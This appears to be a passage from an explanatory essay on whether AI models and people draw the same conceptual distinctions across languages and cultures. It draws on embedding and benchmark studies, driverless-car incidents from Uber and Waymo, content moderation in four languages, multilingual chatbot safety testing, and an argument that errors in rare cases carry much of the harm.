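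| Group of concepts | Average correlation in mBERT | Average correlation in XLM-R-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Socio-cultural | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Nature and motion | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The name of the group is misleading. The group consists of properties, evaluations, colours, times, actions, tools and other objects, and numerals, while kinship is in a different group, with the body. The list of basic vocabulary also does not include concepts such as honour or courtesy, where one would expect cultures to differ most. The result therefore does not show that social life is more universal than nature, but it fits the earlier finding that numbers and other tightly structured sets align well.

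All four correlations are also very low, although every group did better than it would have with concepts matched at random. People who speak different languages surely agree more than this about how basic things are related. The models are seven or eight years old, and they processed each word in isolation. Wang and colleagues had to exclude Javanese because more than half of its usable vectors were identical, a sign of how poorly such models can represent a language. The researchers collected no human judgements, and they present the contrast between the two groups as a prediction to test on people.

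Together, the three studies suggest that common words differ moderately in meaning from their translations, and that these differences follow culture, history and geography to some extent. All three studies rely on computer models of text, so they can't provide an independent standard for judging whether AI models match people.

### Facts, values and distinctions

A test of whether a model understands a culture could measure knowledge of facts, agreement with the culture's values, or the ability to apply its concepts. Someone who has read about the Jahai can state that *plʔeŋ* refers to a smell that attracts tigers. Someone who shares Jahai values might agree with them about how much risk is worth taking for food. Someone who can apply the Jahai concept can smell something unfamiliar and say whether it is *plʔeŋ*. A person or a model could do any one of these without the others.

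Many benchmarks test facts, such as table manners in a particular country, or compare a model's answers with a survey of values. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2025) classify all five earlier benchmarks they list as tests of knowledge. Their own benchmark, SAGE, begins with 210 concepts and records how each one corresponds to concepts in another culture. Some correspond fully. Others overlap only in part, as Chinese *guójiā* does with Spanish *nación* and *estado*. Others have no equivalent, such as *yuán*, roughly a fated affinity between people, which Guo and colleagues warn against translating as *destino* (destiny).

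The questions place these concepts in situations such as art exhibitions and food festivals. Without extra information, the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.41 out of 1 in Chinese. GPT-4o is now old, and the low score partly reflects how hard the questions are. Specialists in culture and language wrote the answer keys, so the benchmark tests whether a model can reason about a concept as scholars describe it. Ordinary speakers might sort the same situations differently and disagree among themselves, as English speakers do about penguins.

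A model can also lose a distinction while working on a problem that depends on it. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of examination questions in Korean, includes one that requires distinguishing two legal categories of vehicle. Korean law defines one category by engine size (1,000 to 1,600 cubic centimetres) and the other by seating (up to 15 seats). In its reasoning, a version of Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters translated both names into the same English term, and then gave the wrong answer. Across the whole benchmark, this model scored more than twice as high as a Korean model with 3 billion parameters, but on 300 questions specific to Korea it got 83 right and the smaller model got 72. General ability seems to have helped much less where the answer depended on local categories.

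### Lexical gaps, kinship and colour

The Korean vehicle example leaves open whether models represent a word as having no single-word English equivalent or simply treat it as the nearest English word. Jung and colleagues tested this with emotion adjectives, including 19 Korean and 27 English words with no single-word equivalent in the other language, using models built specifically for Korean and English.

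For each word, the researchers found the closest word in the other language and measured how close it was using cosine similarity, corrected for words that lie close to almost everything. They repeated the comparison in 4,000 versions of the vectors for each language, varying the model, the layer, the mathematical treatment and the sample of ordinary words. Gap words tended to have weaker matches than ordinary words in 94 per cent of versions for Korean words and 97 per cent for English words.

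Those percentages are less conclusive than they seem because all the versions reuse the same few gap words. A classifier better shows the size of the effect. Given a random gap word and a random ordinary word, it rated the gap word as more likely to be a gap 81 per cent of the time in Korean and 76 per cent in English, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At the setting Jung and colleagues recommend, it found 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones, but it also flagged some words that do have translations.

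The models therefore retain some sign that these words lack a counterpart. A weak match shows that a word is far from the other language's words, but not that the model places it where a Korean speaker would. Rare words might also match weakly because a model has learned them poorly.

Kinship terms produce a different kind of error. Jung and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which translation systems did worse on English sentences with kinship words like "brother" than on sentences without lexical gaps, in all five target languages, including Korean, Japanese and Hungarian. Translating "brother" into Korean requires knowing whether he is older or younger, which English sentences often don't specify. A system may therefore represent the Korean distinction correctly and still lack the information to choose the right word.

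*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with models that take both images and text. The researchers kept the image-processing part the same and varied only the size of the language model, from 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models' use of common colour words shifted noticeably, so how a model names colours depends on its language model as well as on what it can detect in a picture. People also use more than basic terms to talk about colour. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a collection of names that people invented for particular shades, such as "olive oil" and "the swan", which a comparison of words for red and blue would leave out.

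### Spatial relations in 23 languages

English speakers say a cup is "on" a table and a ring is "on" a finger. Korean speakers often describe the ring with a verb that means "fitted on", and a telephone on a wall with a verb that means "hanging". Li and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, follows such habits. They used 71 drawings that linguists have shown to speakers of many languages, and asked the model which term a native speaker would choose.

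For each of seven languages, the researchers had answers from at least 13 speakers. On average, Gemini's answer matched that of at least one speaker for 91 per cent of the drawings. This standard is generous, since one unusual speaker is enough for a match. A stricter score, the share of speakers who gave the same answer as Gemini, averaged 0.48. Because speakers often differ, even the most popular answers could not score 1. For English, Chinese, French and Japanese, Gemini came within 0.15 of the highest possible score.

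Korean had the lowest score on the generous standard. For 15 drawings, Gemini chose a general marker of location that no speaker had used alone. Speakers often used verbs such as "fitted on" or "hanging" instead. In Spanish, Gemini answered *en*, which can mean "in", "on" or "at", for 41 of the 71 drawings, although speakers often preferred something more specific, such as *adentro* for a fish inside a bowl. Both languages have plenty of text. The errors resemble those of the translation model that gave "drink" for "liquor", because the answers are defensible but lack a distinction that speakers make.

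Li and colleagues also removed the drawings and left only the names of the objects, and the average match fell only from 91 to 90 per cent. In nearly all cases, the prompt also supplied an English speaker's term for each scene. Gemini may therefore have drawn on how people usually describe a ring and a finger, without classifying anything in the drawings. This would help with familiar pairs of objects, but less with an arrangement that nobody has described.

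Other tests suggest that models carry English conventions over into other languages. If a ball lies between a speaker and a tree, English speakers say it is in front of the tree. Hausa speakers usually say it is behind the tree, as if the tree faced the same way as they do. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) measured how far GPT-4o's answers about pictures of objects departed from each convention. When the questions were in Hausa, the error was 41 for the English convention and 53 for the Hausa one. The English convention also fitted best in Tamil, whose speakers prefer yet another system.

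GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers machine-translated the questions. They took the Hausa and Tamil preferences from earlier linguistic work rather than showing speakers the same pictures. Hausa also permits the English reading, so the model's answers were unusual but possible. The small amount of Hausa text online may have contributed to those answers.

### Japanese *kono*, *sono* and *ano*

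Japanese speakers choose between three words where English speakers have "this" and "that". *Kono* refers to things near the speaker, *sono* to things near the listener or at a middle distance, and *ano* to things further away. This distinction is a good test because there is plenty of Japanese text and psychologists have recorded which words speakers choose.

The human data come from a 2023 study by Kenny Coventry and colleagues, which covered 874 people and 29 languages. Participants, who believed they were taking a memory test, sat at a long table, pointed to a disk and named it with three words, such as "that black cross". The experimenters moved the disk and noted which word for "this" or "that" each person used. As the disk moved away, the most common choice among Japanese speakers changed from *kono* to *sono* to *ano*. Korean also has three such words, but its speakers tend to use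 the "far" word at the middle distance, so speakers of languages with the same number of these words can still use them for different distances.

Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, adapted this game for models. They generated 60 pictures of a disk on a desk, at distances of 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75 metres, and asked four small open models to describe the disk in the same three-word form. They recorded the probability each model gave each Japanese word.

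Japanese speakers do not all choose the same word at a given distance, so the fair target is the spread of their choices. Watanabe and colleagues compared the spread for people, *P*, with that for a model, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = √{ ½ · [KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)] }

Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical choices and 1 when the two have no choices in common. If half of speakers say *sono* and half say *ano*, a model that always says *sono* is at a distance of about 0.56, and one that always says *kono* is at a distance of 1.

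The largest model, Qwen3-VL 32B, came closest to Japanese speakers overall, but it favoured *kono* wherever the disk was:

| Distance of the disk | Most common choice among speakers | Qwen3-VL 32B's distance from speakers | Distance if all three words were equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 m | *kono* | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 m | *sono* | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 2.75 m | *ano* | 0.75 | 0.51 |

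The other three models favoured *sono* at every distance. They were closest to Japanese speakers at 1.5 metres, where speakers usually choose *sono*, but even there an equal split between the words would have matched speakers better. A model that always prefers one word will sometimes agree with people by chance, and a test at a single distance could have made any of the four models look competent.

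It is less clear that the Japanese distinction itself caused the models' failures. Chinese has two such words, as English does, and Qwen's developers trained it on a great deal of Chinese. Yet Qwen3-VL 32B differed from Chinese speakers by 0.82 for the nearest disk and by only 0.05 for the furthest. Models that judge distance badly in pictures would make mistakes of this kind in any language. The models also often failed at the basic task of identifying the colour and shape. Qwen3-VL 32B got both right in only 22 of the 60 Japanese trials, and Watanabe and colleagues excluded the rest.

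The test covers only half of the distinction, because the pictures show no listener for *sono* to refer to. The researchers also used only one prompt, and much stronger models now exist. Translating that prompt provided another small example of how the concept differs between languages. The researchers wrote it in English and had Gemini translate it into Japanese and Korean, but the literal translations listed only the "near" and "far" words, so the researchers had to add the missing ones by hand.

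### Emotions across cultures

Emotions are a harder case because they can't be measured physically. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated how strongly they would express certain emotions in four everyday situations. Some of these emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, connect people to one another, while others, such as pride and anger, assert independence. Latin Americans reported expressing the connecting emotions more strongly, and European Americans the ones that assert independence.

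The researchers gave the same questions to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and told them to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile. All six expressed the connecting emotions more strongly for every country. On this comparison, their answers matched those of Latin Americans but not those of European Americans. European Americans probably feature most in the models' training text, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to make models warm and agreeable may contribute.

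The models also used less of the rating scale. The researchers measured this with the effective number of answers:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*_i · log *p*_i)

where *p*_i is the share of responses at each of the six points on the scale. Someone who always gave the same rating would score 1, and someone who used all six equally would score 6. People averaged about 5 and models about 3. Making the models' responses more random did not reliably bring them closer to people's. As with appraisals of emotional events, models resembled one another more than they resembled people, with average correlations of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and people.

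Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for 26 emotions, such as joy and fear, in one Gemma 2 model and one Llama 3 model. They then trained a separate program to predict how pleasant and how arousing people had rated a word from that word's features. The ratings covered 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features linked to emotion in both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set of features, and clearly better than features linked to emotion in neither language.

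Adding the features for an emotion to a model's activations also changed what the model wrote. For example, a model that had praised a painting called it an insult after the features for anger were added. The features therefore influence the models' output, as well as carrying information about emotion that an outside program can extract.

This is good evidence that models share a broad map of emotion with people in both languages, but it does not conflict with the evidence of cultural differences. Almost any two people would agree that joy is pleasant and fear is not. The study used the same 26 categories for English and Chinese, so an emotion that only Chinese speakers distinguish had no category of its own. Predictions were also less accurate when the program was trained on one language and tested on the other, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a mixture of universal and language-specific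 meaning. They suggest that Japanese *mono no aware*, the pathos of things, may not translate easily. A model could correctly place it as mildly sad and calm but still fail to predict when a Japanese speaker would feel it.

### Consensus within a country

A model that gives a country's most common answer may still misrepresent the country if people there are divided. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, examined this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for estimating a group's shared answers when there is no answer key. They used World Values Survey questions on 12 subjects, from religion to migration, in ten countries.

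The method starts with a table of how strongly each respondent's answers correlate with every other respondent's. If one shared outlook lies behind most answers, a single pattern will account for much of the table. The strength of the consensus is the share that the largest pattern accounts for:

consensus = *λ*₁ / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*_n)

where each *λ*, an eigenvalue of the table, measures the size of one pattern. If every pair among 60 respondents correlated at 0.3, the consensus would be 0.31. If they all correlated at 0.5, it would be 0.51.

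Pothugunta and Lalor calculated this separately for people and for ten models, which answered on behalf of each country under six different prompts. They also counted how often the two groups had the same consensus answer. They averaged the results for five countries with high ethnic diversity, such as Malaysia and Peru, and five with low diversity, such as Japan and Greece. The table gives both averages, with the more diverse countries first:

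| Subject | Same consensus answer | Models' consensus minus people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values | 100%, 80% | +0.17, +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80%, 88% | +0.23, +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +0.20, +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −0.03, −0.31 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the right answer for a country but made it look more united than it is. On science and technology, their answers agreed strongly with each other but usually differed from people's. On happiness, the models' answers agreed less than people's did. Overall, the models overstated the consensus in 18 of the 24 averages.

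Some of this excess comes from the design. Ten models with six prompts each are not 60 independent respondents, and five of the models belong to the Qwen family. It is also reasonable for a model asked to represent Japan to give a typical Japanese answer every time. But users who ask a model what people in Japan think will get that same answer, with little sign of how many people disagree. The survey also measures opinions, so even a perfect score would not show that a model makes the same distinctions as people in a country.

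### Naming the culture in the prompt

Telling a model which culture to represent is the easiest remedy, and it often helps with values. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a survey that scores countries on six scales, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. With no country named, five of the eight models had scores closest to those of the United States, measured by total distance across the six scales.

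Naming the country moved seven of the eight models closer to people's answers overall. Among the models that started reasonably close, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, by 31 per cent, while Llama 3.1 became 27 per cent worse. Across all the models, the distance fell by 22 per cent for India, 19 per cent for Japan and 17 per cent for China. Japan and China were still difficult to match, and neither of the two DeepSeek models matched China closely, although a Chinese company built them. The distance rose slightly for Iran and by 14 per cent for France. Every model told to answer as if from France ended up closer to the United States than to France. A shortage of French text is unlikely to explain this result.

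The language of the prompt can matter as much as the country it names. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked the models to answer as Mexicans and Chileans, all six matched the human patterns better in English than in Spanish. The models may have learned more about Latin Americans from English descriptions than from Spanish text. Replacing the rating scale with a choice between two options helped most models identify Latin Americans as more expressive overall, but five of the six still portrayed European Americans as favouring the connecting emotions.

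There is less evidence that such instructions help a model make a distinction. Li and colleagues told Gemini to respond as a native speaker of each language would, but it still chose the general Korean marker for 15 of the 71 drawings. They did not report results without that instruction, so it may have prevented other errors.

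## Evidence from systems in use

Experiments with drawings and word lists can isolate a single distinction, but they don't test systems that people depend on. Accident investigations, recall notices and interviews with content moderators do cover such systems, but it is hard to work out why a failure happened. A self-driving car may fail to stop for someone because its sensors missed the person (poor perception), its software lacked some fact about how people behave on roads (missing knowledge), it grouped the person with the wrong things (a different concept), or it followed a rule its engineers chose (a design choice). Only a different concept would be direct evidence of the disagreement that studies of representations measure.

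### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timed record of what the software did.

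The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and used the label to help predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. It also used each object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
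| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

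The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. She was crossing the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second by design, because Uber was concerned about violent braking at false alarms. By then the car could not stop within its braking limits. In that situation, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gently, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

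The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and it had to build up to that gradually. Stopping from 45 miles per hour within those limits takes roughly 42 metres, a distance the car covered in a little over two seconds before the collision. The radar had detected the woman more than three seconds before the car got that close, so without the lost time it could probably have stopped.

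Poor perception is only part of the explanation. The sensors had no reported faults and detected the pedestrian early, but the software never labelled her correctly. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software assumed no destination for such pedestrians, but it might still have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian.

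The software didn't strictly need a correct label, since anything moving across the road towards the car's lane was a reason to slow down. It discarded the object's earlier positions, which mattered whatever the label was. The software failed to judge what was relevant, but this failure followed from the engineers' design, so it is weak evidence about whether a model that learns from examples would acquire a different concept of a pedestrian.

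Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after relabelling it and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car from hitting her. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation can't show which changes would have been enough to prevent the crash.

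The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also cited Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired, and weak state oversight. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The software's error was fatal partly because Uber had removed or weakened other safeguards.

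### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo reported one cause to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account.

Waymo's cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour, then continued. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this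 behaviour and no collisions.

In these cases the cars had recognised the bus and begun to respond correctly, so they seem to have had the right concept and the right rule. But the software then gave priority to keeping clear of the bus, which makes sense when a bus is trying to pull out but not when children may be crossing the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before August, so the fault appeared only after Waymo changed a different part of the software.

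By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars to give priority to staying stopped for a school bus. The incidents continued, and at least one had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes that incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting.

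The software handled the first part of this encounter better than the people around it did, and the remote assistant made the decisive mistake. But Waymo's design allowed one wrong answer from that assistant to override a correct stop. It isn't clear why the car needed the assistant's input, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

A later Waymo recall also concerned how cars responded to something they had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to drive through.

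In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school bus update had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Content moderation in four languages

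Social media companies use software and people to decide which posts to remove. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, studied how this works for speakers of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua. Its reports on single languages include Elswah's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) and *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024), and Thakur's *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (2025). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares all four languages.

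Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed users, moderators, company staff and language activists, and held discussions with people who build language technology. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. Among Tamil respondents, 58 per cent said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The figure was 42 per cent for Quechua, 41 per cent for Maghrebi Arabic and 22 per cent for Kiswahili.

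Some of these removals will have been correct, and users can often only guess at the reason for them, so the figures are not error rates. CDT classes all four languages as low-resource, so a shortage of training text can't easily explain why the figures differ so much. Elswah and colleagues also point to political history, such as the marginalisation of Tamil in Sri Lanka, and to governments' legal powers to request removals.

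In the interviews, Tamil users reported that platforms did not act on caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Former Quechua moderators described harmful posts that stayed up because the words in them had no Spanish equivalent and the policies were in Spanish. This is the no-counterpart problem in a written policy rather than in a model. More Quechua text would not have helped the moderators, who understood the words but needed a policy that covered their meaning.

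Moderators made other mistakes because they lacked local knowledge. The Kiswahili word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, according to CDT's report, quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Why Kiswahili content moderation is nightmare for social media giants*. Elswah and colleagues found that most Kiswahili moderation was done by Kenyans, who could easily misread a friendly Tanzanian post. Companies also gave Tunisian moderators posts from the Gulf, and expected a few Quechua speakers to cover varieties that differ greatly. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) describes a TikTok moderator who spent his days watching videos he did not understand.

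Moderators told CDT that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. A moderator who reviews 1,000 items in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each, which is little time to look up an unfamiliar word.

It is uncertain how far AI contributed to these errors. Platforms use keyword filters and trained classifiers, which CDT's interviewees considered error-prone, but companies disclose little about how these tools perform. Thakur, in *New CDT research report*, attributes inaccurate automatic moderation of Maghrebi Arabic to inadequate data on its dialects and a lack of diversity among the developers. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. As its title suggests, the paper addresses systemic problems in how developers build these systems as well as the supply of data.

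Adapting the rules to each country would correct some mistakes but create others. TikTok, for example, allowed posts about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania. Its moderators also allowed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from Tunisia but removed it if it came from the Gulf. Elswah and colleagues warn that such rules can suppress posts by people who challenge local norms, including on women's rights. A moderation system could closely match a country's prevailing distinctions and still treat a minority there unfairly.

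### Safety tests of chatbots in ten languages

For chatbots, controlled tests provide better evidence than individual incidents. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from the European Union and eight countries, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya. Anyone can download both models, which are now several generations old. The test covered ten languages, ranging from English and French to Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

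The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Some were harmless. Human annotators judged whether each reply was safe and relevant. On average, they accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's replies and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. On privacy, the best of the other languages did better than English. A shortage of text doesn't explain the lower results well, since the models also did worse in Japanese and Mandarin, which have plenty of it. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

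Some failures were due to poor language ability. Asked in Telugu whether a man was someone's biological parent, one model produced incoherent text about a film star, then switched to English and described an American actress. Such a reply does not show whether the model has a sound concept of privacy.

Other replies were fluent but missed what mattered. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained the technical requirements and recommended consulting a legal professional. Annotators rejected the reply because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the test. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge, since it mentioned the law, but it treated the request as mainly a technical question.

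A third model also graded the replies and accepted the one about the hair because it was factual and contained a warning. Both models therefore treated a warning as enough when people did not. This was the most common reason the grading model and the annotators disagreed. They disagreed on 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 per cent in four of the ten languages, including Kiswahili.

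Annotators accepted about 79 per cent of replies across the two models, so a grader that accepted every reply would disagree with them on about 21 per cent. If Japanese annotators accepted a similar share, the grading model did only slightly better in Japanese than a grader that accepted everything.

People's standards also depend on where they are. One prompt treated the use of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" as a possible copyright violation. But the annotators of the Cantonese replies applied Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. They might therefore have considered a refusal mistaken, even if it seemed cautious in another country.

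Most of the test's results come from a single run, few people checked each language, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes also translated most of the prompts from English, so the test could easily miss harms that depend on a local distinction, such as the Quechua insults that the Spanish policies did not cover.

### How often such failures happen

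Calculating how often a system fails in unusual situations requires counting the situations as well as the failures. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 23 times in Austin and nine times in Atlanta. Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States.

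If "thousands" meant 2,000 encounters a week for 20 weeks, or 40,000 in total, the 32 incidents would be fewer than one in a thousand. But the incidents come from only two cities, and if those cities accounted for a tenth of the encounters, the rate there would be one in 125. Waymo's figure may also include buses that were driving normally with their signals off, which would make the rate for stopped buses even higher.

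The count of failures is uncertain too. Austin's buses had cameras that recorded violations, but a district without cameras would miss many. Media reports prompted the first NHTSA investigation, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so cases that journalists didn't hear about could have gone unnoticed. Waymo has received no citations since March, which may reflect better driving, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

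Even an accurate rate would need to be compared with the rate for human drivers. Waymo considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall notice does not give the figures. The five other vehicles in Austin suggest that the human rate isn't negligible, but one incident isn't enough to estimate it.

A long record of ordinary driving doesn't solve the problem. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Suppose that on one trip in a thousand, somebody crossed in front of the car away from a crosswalk. That would make only 50 such crossings. If the cars had handled all of them safely, the true failure rate could still have been 6 per cent, because the chance of getting through 50 crossings at that rate is

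(1 − 0.06)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty.

The chatbot test has a known number of cases, but the institutes chose the prompts to look for problems, so a 15 per cent failure rate on the test does not mean that a model fails in 15 per cent of ordinary conversations. For moderation, even the number of mistakes is unknown, because a harmful post that nobody reports and no filter detects is not recorded as an error.

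## Why disagreement in unusual cases could matter most for safety

A failure rate of one in a thousand may be too high if the failures involve children crossing the road to a school bus. Similar reasoning supports a broader argument about AI safety, that agreement between models and people matters most in the situations that tests rarely cover. The argument has five premises:

1. Reliance: people rely on models' relevance judgements, their sense of what matters in a situation.
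2. Testing: tests mostly sample common cases.
3. Generalisation: agreement in common cases does not guarantee agreement in unusual ones.
4. Stakes: some unusual cases carry high stakes.
5. Optimisation: a system that searches hard for the option with the highest score may seek out unusual cases.

If all five premises hold, a model could do well on tests while its disagreements with people in edge cases cause most of the harm. The optimisation premise strengthens the argument but isn't essential, because edge cases also occur when no system is searching for them.

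The premises about reliance, testing and generalisation are fairly easy to accept. On reliance, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) states its finding in its title. On testing, most of the word lists that researchers use to compare models with people contain everyday words. On generalisation, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model trained to predict people's preferences can be accurate overall and still fail systematically on one group of prompts, or for a minority of those people.

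### How much of the harm comes from edge cases

Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1 per cent are edge cases. It agrees with people on 99 per cent of the common cases and 60 per cent of the edge cases, and every disagreement is an error by the model. It then makes 99 errors in the 9,900 common cases and 40 in the 100 edge cases, so its overall agreement is 98.6 per cent.

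If an error in an edge case costs *c* times as much as an error in a common case, the share of the harm that comes from edge cases is

40*c* / (40*c* + 99)

| Cost of an edge-case error, relative to a common one | Share of harm from edge cases |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 98% |

The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that errors do more harm in edge cases than in common ones. If all errors are equally harmful, edge cases cause far more harm than their number suggests, but common cases still cause most of it. Edge cases cause more than half once their errors are about two and a half times as harmful as those in common cases.

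Developers who choose improvements by overall agreement can also end up fixing the wrong errors. Suppose that each edge error does 100 times as much harm as a common error, and that developers have time to halve only one kind. Halving the common errors would raise overall agreement to 99.1 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent for halving the edge errors. But it would reduce the harm by only about 1 per cent, compared with 49 per cent.

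An ordinary test would be unlikely to detect the problem. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about ten edge cases. A model that agreed with people on 60 per cent of edge cases would make about 14 errors in the whole sample, compared with about 11 for a model that agreed on 90 per cent. Chance could easily produce a difference of three errors.

### Why searching for high scores finds unusual cases

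The optimisation premise comes from work on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A common example is a school that teaches to the test, so that scores stop reflecting what pupils know. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which apply to unusual cases.

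In regressional Goodhart, a proxy equals the true goal plus random noise. Selecting the highest proxy scores also selects for lucky noise, so the winners are worse than their scores suggest. *Why the tails come apart*, an essay from 2014, describes the same effect in correlated measures. Tennis players with fast serves tend to be good, but those with the very fastest serves are not the very best players. If two measures follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, people four standard deviations above the mean on one will average only two above it on the other. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* discusses exceptions to this tendency, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger, who reached the top in bodybuilding, film and politics.

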